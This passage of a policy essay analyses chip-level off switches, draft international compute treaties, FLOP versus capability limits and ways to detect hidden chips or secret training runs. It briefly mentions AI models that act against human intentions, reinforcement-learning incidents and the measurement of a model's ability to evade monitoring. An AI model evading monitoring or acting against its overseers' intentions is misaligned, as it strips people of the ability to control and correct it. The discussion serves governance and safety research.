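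Building such an enclosure around an AI chip is hard. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the casing without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also difficult because nobody should be able to reopen a sealed unit. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that a unit can keep working after a few failures.

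High-security enclosures exist for much smaller jobs. In April 2025, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the top rating in the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost would determine whether a government could remove the switch from a few hundred chips in a year or from most of its stock.

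FlexHEG's developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, the same month that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from around the start of 2026. The essay found that by then progress had stalled and no FlexHEG project was active. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were working on physical protection for AI hardware.

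Simpler mechanisms of this kind are common. CNAS (2024) notes that the iPhone blocks unauthorised applications and that Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google owns the chips it checks, and an iPhone doesn't have to withstand years of attacks by a national laboratory.

### Does a treaty need a tamper-proof chip?

A tamper-proof device would defeat every attempt to alter it, but no engineer can promise that against a state. A tamper-resistant device makes alteration slow and expensive. A tamper-evident device may do little to prevent alteration, but it leaves traces that an inspector can find.

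A January 2024 CNAS report argued that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion for treaties, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. A state will be more willing to keep its own chips under a treaty if it expects to find out in time when a rival has freed some of its chips from control.

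The traces don't have to be perfect. If a state had opened 5% of its chips, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one opened chip. If they recognised the damage only half the time, they would need to examine 120 for the same chance of detecting it. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but a cheating state would have to do this on thousands of devices without one visible mistake. The inspectors would also need access to the chips, including any that the government wanted to hide.

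Evidence of tampering is much less useful once a government breaks the treaty openly, because the government no longer has anything to hide and can expel the inspectors. It could then put thousands of specialists to work removing the switches from its chips. How long they would need depends on tamper resistance, so even a treaty that relies on inspections in ordinary years would benefit from switches that take a long time to remove. For a pause of one to two years, it would be enough if a state needed more than two years to remove the switches from a large share of its chips.

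Physical attacks have to be repeated on each chip, so they are slow even for a rich state. Ansari is more worried about a state that interferes with the chips' design or manufacture, because one hidden weakness could then affect a whole production run. The same access might also let the state plant a way to sabotage other countries' chips. Governments therefore have a reason to insist on taking part in the design, even though everyone else has reason to distrust what they contribute. Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one corrupt supplier couldn't control it.

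### Ratings and development times

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related ways of governing AI by how close they were to use. These are the ratings for the ones that bear most directly on an off switch:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote checks using the security features of commercial chips | Near-term |
| Embedded off switches | Requires R&D |
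| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need signatures from several parties | Speculative |

"Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari puts FlexHEG in this category despite the 2024 demonstration, which is reasonable because that prototype was far from a sealed device that could withstand attack by a state. The speculative rating raises doubts about Buterin's scheme, which also depends on several signatures. A computer can easily check three signatures, but nobody has worked out who should hold the keys for a training run or what happens when a keyholder doesn't respond. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), also from April, agrees that most hardware does not yet support full governance by the chip itself, though it considers protecting a model's weights achievable on current machines.

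Ansari estimates that the least mature mechanisms need 18 months to four years of research and development, then another four years before enough chips have them. A programme that began this month would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work to when chips with built-in FlexHEG displace older ones in frontier AI development. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a longer estimate for fully tamper-proof hardware, 6 to 12 years from early 2026, but 3 to 8 years for tamper-evident parts fitted to existing machines.

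These estimates all assume that chip companies cooperate, which they have little commercial reason to do. AI tools might speed up the engineering considerably, but anyone trying to break the result could use the same tools.

### The chips already sold

Suppose that chips with the switch start shipping in year 0, and that sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year and continue to do so. The world's total compute then grows at the same rate. After t years, chips without the switch make up 1/2.5^t of the total, if none of them wear out. The share that has the switch is lower if some manufacturers leave it out, or if sales stop growing in year 0, perhaps because a treaty limits them:

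| Years after shipping begins | Share with the switch, sales growing 2.5-fold | Same growth, one-tenth of new compute lacks the switch | Sales flat from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| 2 | 84% | 76% | 65% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% | 73% |

On the most favourable assumptions, the switch cannot reach 40% of the world's compute after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. If a tenth of new compute lacks the switch, the share of compute with the switch can never reach 90%, so Buterin's cut of 90 to 99% becomes impossible.

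Even a small percentage of chips out of reach can be a lot of hardware. If shipping had begun in May 2026, when the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents, those 20 million would be only 6% of the total three years later, but they would still be enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 chips. Each cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

Each year spent developing the switch adds to the number of chips without it. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, starting to build the switch into new chips in November 2027 would leave 79 million H100-equivalents without it, and starting in May 2030 would leave about 780 million. Growth may well slow before then, but new chips would then also take longer to outnumber the old ones.

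None of the ways to deal with old chips is very satisfactory. A firmware update is quick, but the government that controls the manufacturer can have it reversed. Engineers could fit a FlexHEG device to existing machines, for instance in place of a server's network card. Petrie and Aarne think this might take two to four years if the integration goes smoothly, and it would cover chips in countries that can't buy the newest models. But added parts are easier to separate from the chip. Scrapping everything would be the most secure option, but replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents from May would cost $300 billion, assuming $15,000 each. Governments would probably start with the largest data centres, where a few thousand visits could deal with a large part of the stock, and accept that some smaller ones would keep unmodified chips.

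### When the signatures weaken

A switch that survives every physical attack still fails if somebody can forge the licences. The main version of Petrie's security block checks them with ECDSA, a widely used signature method that a large enough quantum computer could break. Petrie also lists as a threat that a state might secretly know of a weakness in such a method.

A chip designed in 2027 might go on sale in 2030 and run until 2035 or later, so its signatures have to stay secure for most of a decade after the design is final. Petrie proposes using several kinds of block on each chip, with different signature methods, including some that resist quantum computers and some that don't rely on cryptography at all. An attacker who broke one method would free only the blocks that use it. The design would prevent anyone from replacing the broken method, but it would also prevent anyone from slipping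 in a new key.

FlexHEG devices can accept a new algorithm through an update if enough of the agreed parties sign it. Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change who those parties are and how many of them must agree, so the same procedure can transfer control of every chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026) similarly identifies the governing authority as whoever holds the signing key that the hardware trusts, in its design for licensing AI agents.

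One solution is to separate the power to replace keys from the power to change who holds them. Permanent logic in the chip could fix the number of key holders and the number of signatures required, and let each holder replace only its own key. The holder would sign its new public key with both its old secret key and a backup key that uses an unrelated method. The backup is necessary because anyone who broke the everyday method could forge replacement keys as well as licences. If the device needed new software to check the new method, all the holders would have to sign that software, and the permanent logic would prevent the software from changing the list of holders.

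The drawback is that nobody can repair a mistake in the permanent logic, a problem that Petrie and Aarne raise about any rule that updates can't change. A fixed list also causes trouble when an organisation on it closes. The organisation could pass its place to a successor by signing the successor's key, but only while it still had its own key.

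## What would a compute treaty have to limit?

An off switch in a chip can only stop that chip. Governments still need a treaty to decide who installs the switches, which chips need them, what owners may do with their chips in ordinary times, and what happens when a country leaves. A treaty can also limit compute without switches if its members agree on a compute cap, put their chips in known buildings, and let inspectors monitor what the chips do.

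The fullest text of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's proposed halt has no end date and could last for decades, whereas Buterin's soft pause would last a year or two.

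Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft sets numerical limits on training and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond them aims at superintelligence.

### Limits on training

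The limits in Articles II and IV apply to the FLOP that go into a training run:

| Limit | Size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and approval begin | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | under 2 minutes | $7,000 |
| Ban on further training of a finished model | 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 17 minutes | $70,000 |
| Ban on all training | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 2.8 hours | $700,000 |

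The times extend a calculation by Scher and colleagues, in which H100s run 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. The costs are based on a price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. For larger runs, the developer must first give the coalition's technical body its code, an estimate of the FLOP and supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model behaves worryingly. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

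The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which can cost less than a million dollars. The American kill switch bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit there because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. They point out that earlier treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

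The draft lets people keep running existing models, even those trained above the banned level. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times that level, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Many of the older models have published weights, so a ban on their use would be hopeless anyway. The 10^23 FLOP limit only stops developers from training existing models much further. The halt would therefore freeze AI at roughly the level it had reached when the agreement took effect, and every stronger model released before then raises that level.

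### Limits on chips

A large data centre could pass the banned level in an afternoon, so the draft also controls where chips are. Under Article V, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept at a declared and monitored site. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

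Members have 120 days to find, list and gather these groups. They then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners, but smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger building, where their owners would use them remotely. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

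Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 because a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level. They consider lowering it to 8, but smaller clusters are harder to find. They also consider staging the declarations, with ten days to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Staging would help an inspectorate that is still hiring, but it would give a cheater more time to hide the smaller sites.

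Article VI extends the controls to factories. Inspectors follow each new AI chip from manufacture to a declared site, and a factory they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. Members can normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chip-making machines need the agreement of both the United States and China. The governing council may cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile and then leaves the treaty.

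Article VII provides for continuous checks at the declared sites, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The technical body can restrict the speed of the chips or of the links between them, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model. The article also lists an off switch as one option, which would let the council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify what they were doing, but the draft doesn't depend on it. If the checks at a site aren't good enough, the owner has to power the chips off, and inspectors keep verifying that they stay off.

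Article XI gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Article X requires the member to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a council decision, though no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to check whether the limits are still low enough.

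### Limits on research

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered or undeclared sites, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, remains unrestricted. The technical body would decide which restricted topics researchers may pursue under supervision and which nobody may pursue, fund, teach or publish.

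Under Article IX, each country sets up an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden topics and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on those topics, track where they work now and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

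Many people will find this part of the draft too intrusive, because a lecturer could break the law by explaining a training method, and foreign officials could question an engineer about a job she had left. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a halt would fail without it. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute each year. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and a treaty would have to monitor those. Progress can also jump with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as worth about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might also need few chips from the start.

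This reply is convincing for a halt of decades, since watching some thousands of researchers is less intrusive than watching everybody's computer. It is much weaker for a pause of one or two years, because ordinary progress over that time would not make it possible to train a frontier model on a laptop. A short pause could probably do without the research ban, unless AI systems were speeding up the research.

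Legal precedents offer the draft little support. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, including information that private citizens worked out for themselves. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech. Nuclear weapons research also took place mainly in government laboratories, while AI research is spread over companies, universities and public websites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a ban harder.

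### Who can stop what?

An executive council governs MIRI's coalition. It begins with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree on every new measure, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Amendments need only the council's agreement. Other members may send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

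This makes new training easy to stop, because either country's inspector can block any run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere in the coalition, by refusing to sign. But the council decides whether to remotely disable chips that are already running, and the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, could each block the use of the switch on its own chips. As drafted, the switch would therefore work only on other countries' chips.

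In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention two possible remedies that the draft itself doesn't include. The two countries could install mutual kill switches, so that either could permanently shut off the other's clusters. Or all new chips could need continuing approval from several parties, which is close to Buterin's licence. With mutual kill switches, a country can shut off its rival's chips and keep its own running, so in a crisis each side has a reason to act first. If one licence serves every chip, no country can stop its rival's chips without also stopping its own.

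The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same FLOP limits but a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected to two-year terms. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the council could overrule the United States or China. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond to a report of it within 30 days, whereas in MIRI's November draft such a run can't start without two signatures.

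An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap, from 2023, required each government to prepare and test an emergency plan for halting a dangerous training run on its own territory, but no member could halt a run on another's territory. The treaty banned systems above 10^24 FLOP, a cap that GPT-4, released in March 2023, already exceeded, and required safeguards for those above 10^21. It would have taken effect after only two ratifications, and a conference in Geneva would have reviewed the cap at least once a year. It was stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it banned the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their training.

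A later, multi-sovereign proposal would create an international organisation to control compute. It would gather most of the world's frontier chips at a few secure sites and supervise all of the most advanced AI development there. It could punish a member by cutting off that member's access to advanced models and, in the most serious cases, to compute. Members would not have to trust the organisation completely, because they could stop development themselves. A large enough minority of them, perhaps 30%, could trigger remote off switches or force a pause that the organisation opposed. If that failed, a single state could attack a site with missiles, so the sites would be built far from cities.

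With a 30% rule and 20 members, six countries could shut down a site that the other 14 wanted to keep open. That gives countries without an AI industry a real say, which they don't have in MIRI's draft, and makes it hard for a coalition to protect a dangerous project. But the six could also choose which site to stop, so a bloc might use the switch against a rival. Only states with the right missiles could bomb a data centre as a last resort, and one of them could do so because its government had misjudged the danger.

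The drafts also differ on withdrawal. A country could leave the 2023 treaty on six months' notice and keep all its chips. MIRI's Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must hand over its covered clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently inoperable. A government leaving to build superintelligence is unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

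### Which of the tools exist?

In July 2025, three of the same researchers listed 35 technical measures that governments might need for a halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready each one was:

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High (no technological hurdle) | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting compute thresholds, protecting whistleblowers |
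| Medium (needs significant effort) | 12 | Gathering chips in declared sites, inspecting chip factories, securing model weights, defining capability thresholds |
| Low (no working prototype, or important parts undefined) | 8 | Controls built into chips, monitoring by software, controls on consumer hardware, models that nobody can retrain |

A high rating means that engineers have no problem left to solve, even if nobody is doing the work. Governments know how to inspect a data centre, for example, but no international agency has the staff or the legal right to inspect them all. The ratings also suggest that a treaty could have a crude off switch long before it had a good one, because Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls, including kill switches, as high and controls inside the chip as low.

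They also describe a treaty that limits only the production of chips. Rival states could verify it easily, because a closed chip factory uses little electricity and satellites can show whether it is operating. This treaty would avoid most of the inspections in MIRI's draft. But existing chips would keep working, so a production ban would have slowed AI far more if it had started several years ago.

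### Limiting compute or limiting capability

Compute matters to a treaty only because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. FLOP are easier to predict, because inspectors can calculate them from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run.

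A FLOP limit misses some of the gains from later training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. MIRI's draft counts both as training. But a FLOP limit counts every operation equally, and a modest amount of well-designed reinforcement learning may add more skill than the same compute spent on more pretraining. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

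Using more compute to run a model can also improve its results, without further training. The model can reason at greater length, make many attempts and keep the best, or divide a job among thousands of copies. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and 100,000 H100s run it at 10% of their top speed. They produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second each. A ban on training would still allow all of this. If the copies do AI research, they may find the better algorithms that the treaty is meant to prevent.

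Scher and colleagues warned in August 2025 that once a model could automate a large part of AI research, a treaty would have to control the running of models as well as their training. They judged that the models of the time didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is already out of date, and a treaty signed now would probably need to control both. A limit on the number of chips a country may operate would restrict both, and so would Buterin's licence.

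OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limiting capability instead. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, argues for keeping superintelligence within limits relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits, so this is not a treaty between states, although states could adopt the same measure. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but a limit that rises whenever companies show enough safeguards depends entirely on who decides what is enough.

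The suggested measure is perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as a shared yardstick earlier that month, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p across these tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 1/8, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity would be 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for everyone until the safeguards are ready.

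If a company finds a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP limit lets it build a much stronger model, while a perplexity limit stops it at the same point as before. For this reason, Tenobrus, a commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one for setting the pace.

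Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His figures, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

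Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to cheat, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

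Kaplan's measures are closer to what people fear, but they would be hard to use in a treaty between rivals. A model has to be trained before it can be tested, and MIRI's draft is meant to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. A government could also submit a weaker model for testing and keep the stronger one. Compute is easier to check because an inspector can count chips and measure their electricity use without seeing the model. A workable treaty would probably use FLOP to decide which runs need permission, and capability tests to decide whether to lower the FLOP limit. MIRI's Article XIII already provides for such tests, though only on models trained within the limits.

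### When would the halt end?

MIRI's agreement has unlimited duration, and its articles set no test for lifting the halt. A government could reasonably refuse to give up so much without knowing what would end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the paper that accompanies the draft. Researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of success lasting years and broad agreement on which methods work for superintelligence. States would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

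Scher and colleagues defend the length of the halt by pointing out that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and governments can end a long halt early if the work goes well. Some AI companies hope for a much shorter delay, in which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because an AI capable of solving the problem may already be too dangerous to trust.

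The conditions are sensible but difficult to meet during the halt. Researchers would test their methods on existing models and on new ones trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, while the danger is supposed to come from far more capable systems. Eventually someone would have to train a larger model to find out whether the methods still work. The monitored project could do that, but only after the United States and China had both agreed. Whichever country expected to gain less could keep objecting that the evidence was too weak.

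## Could hidden chips and secret training be detected?

A treaty that limits training depends on each side's ability to check that the other is complying. Inspectors would have to count the AI chips that exist, find any that a government hasn't declared, and check what the declared ones are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight existing proposals by these tasks. Most of the measures supervise declared chips, and relatively few would help find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as the number of chips needed for dangerous training falls.

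### Counting the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, since so few firms can make them. MIRI's draft would have inspectors follow each new chip from there to a declared site. They could also compare a maker's figures with its suppliers' records. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so anyone who secretly made 100,000 H100s would also have to hide the purchase of half a million stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would be enough for new chips. Nobody could realistically build a secret factory for frontier chips today, though that may change if simpler chips become good enough.

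After the sale, owners would register where their chips are and report each resale. A dishonest owner can file false entries, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. Inspectors would also install tamper-evident cameras to see whether anyone moves a chip out of a building between visits, but the cameras would not reveal chips that never arrived there.

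A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a random number to sign and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip's secret key is within 1,000 km of the server. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Frankfurt. The check is too coarse to identify a building, and it fails if the owner extracts the key and puts it in another machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that current chips protect their keys well enough. If a chip stops replying, the check can't show whether it is hidden, broken or in storage.

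### How many chips are missing?

Factory records don't show where chips went after they were sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI couldn't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is roughly the most anyone could be hiding. Most of the million probably belong to ordinary businesses that never announced their purchases.

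Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, either. Epoch AI had located just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only public information.

Smuggling accounts for some of the gap. American export controls have barred many of the best AI chips from sale in China, so smugglers buy them through companies in other countries. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The chipmaker's records list each smuggled chip under the front company that bought it, so an audit of sales would count these chips but record the wrong location for them.

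A million hidden chips would be only 5% of the total, but if a pause stopped 99% of the rest, the hidden chips would outnumber the roughly 190,000 other chips still running by about five to one.

### How small a site could do the work?

The size of site that inspectors need to find depends on the limit they are enforcing, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. If an H100-class chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a training run uses 40% of that, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second and reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

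| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power draw | What an observer would see outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 16–24 kW | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 100–150 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1–1.5 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 10–15 MW | Large cooling towers beside a small building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100–150 MW | Heavy power lines and industrial cooling |

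MIRI's figure of two years for 16 chips assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic. The power figures assume 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, the network and some of the cooling.

A state could easily hide 16 or 100 chips, and probably 1,000. Hiding 10,000 would take effort. Hiding 100,000 would be very difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out for a determined government.

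Whether satellites can spot a hidden data centre depends mostly on its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment usually found beside a much larger building. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on supermarkets and offices. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

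Infrared images add some evidence, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. Its electricity records show a similarly flat load. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and hundreds of ordinary data centres draw more than 10 megawatts. A site that draws 100 kilowatts is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A government can also withhold the records or generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

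These methods suit a high limit on training much better than a low one. A site with 10,000 chips, around the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is over a hundred times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Two of the other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which the same site would take about eight years to reach. To enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, inspectors would have to rely on tracking the chips.

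### Under the sea and underground

A government might hide its chips from satellites by putting them underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether anyone could train a frontier model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Cooling would be easy, and existing submarine cables could carry the 150 to 200 MW needed.

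Repairs would be much harder on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed. But those servers weren't being used to train a large model. Such training depends on thousands of network connections that technicians regularly have to clean or plug back in. If faults were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 run, the operator of a seabed data center would need a lot of spare equipment or have to keep raising capsules for repairs.

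An infrared satellite probably wouldn't detect the heat from a running underwater site except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the noise, but analysts would struggle to identify the source. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, whose hulls are similar to the site's capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

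Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or inside what looks like a factory. I expect the factory would be harder to find, because it could have its own power lines and cooling without looking odd. Seismic sensors can detect digging and the vibration of underground machinery, but they have to be placed nearby, so someone must already suspect the site.

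### Splitting one training run between many sites

A cheating state could split a training run across several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided between 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the size that satellites reliably find. They think a government would accept this arrangement even if it raised the cost by 30%.

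In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second can carry that in under three minutes, so sites that combined their changes once an hour would spend less than 5% of their time waiting. Combining changes so rarely can make the training less effective, and engineers are still working out how rarely it can be done at large scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the losses will be minimal, so that its plans still work if small sites matter as much as large ones.

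Splitting the run does give inspectors more chances to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But they would need to find it early, because even with a 30% penalty, 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. The best time to catch the project is therefore during the months when people are buying and installing the chips.

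### People who might talk

Large AI projects involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be over 99%. With 30 people, it would be 26%.

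A government would pick the 30 people for loyalty and watch them closely. The number of people needed is also likely to fall as AI systems do more of the engineering. Inspectors could improve their chances by meeting employees regularly in private, showing them what their employer has declared, and offering rewards or asylum to anyone who reports a lie. Interviews might also expose people who have agreed on a false story but can't keep it consistent. These methods need no new technology and could uncover hidden sites as well as misuse of declared ones. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informers' families.

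### Checking what declared chips do

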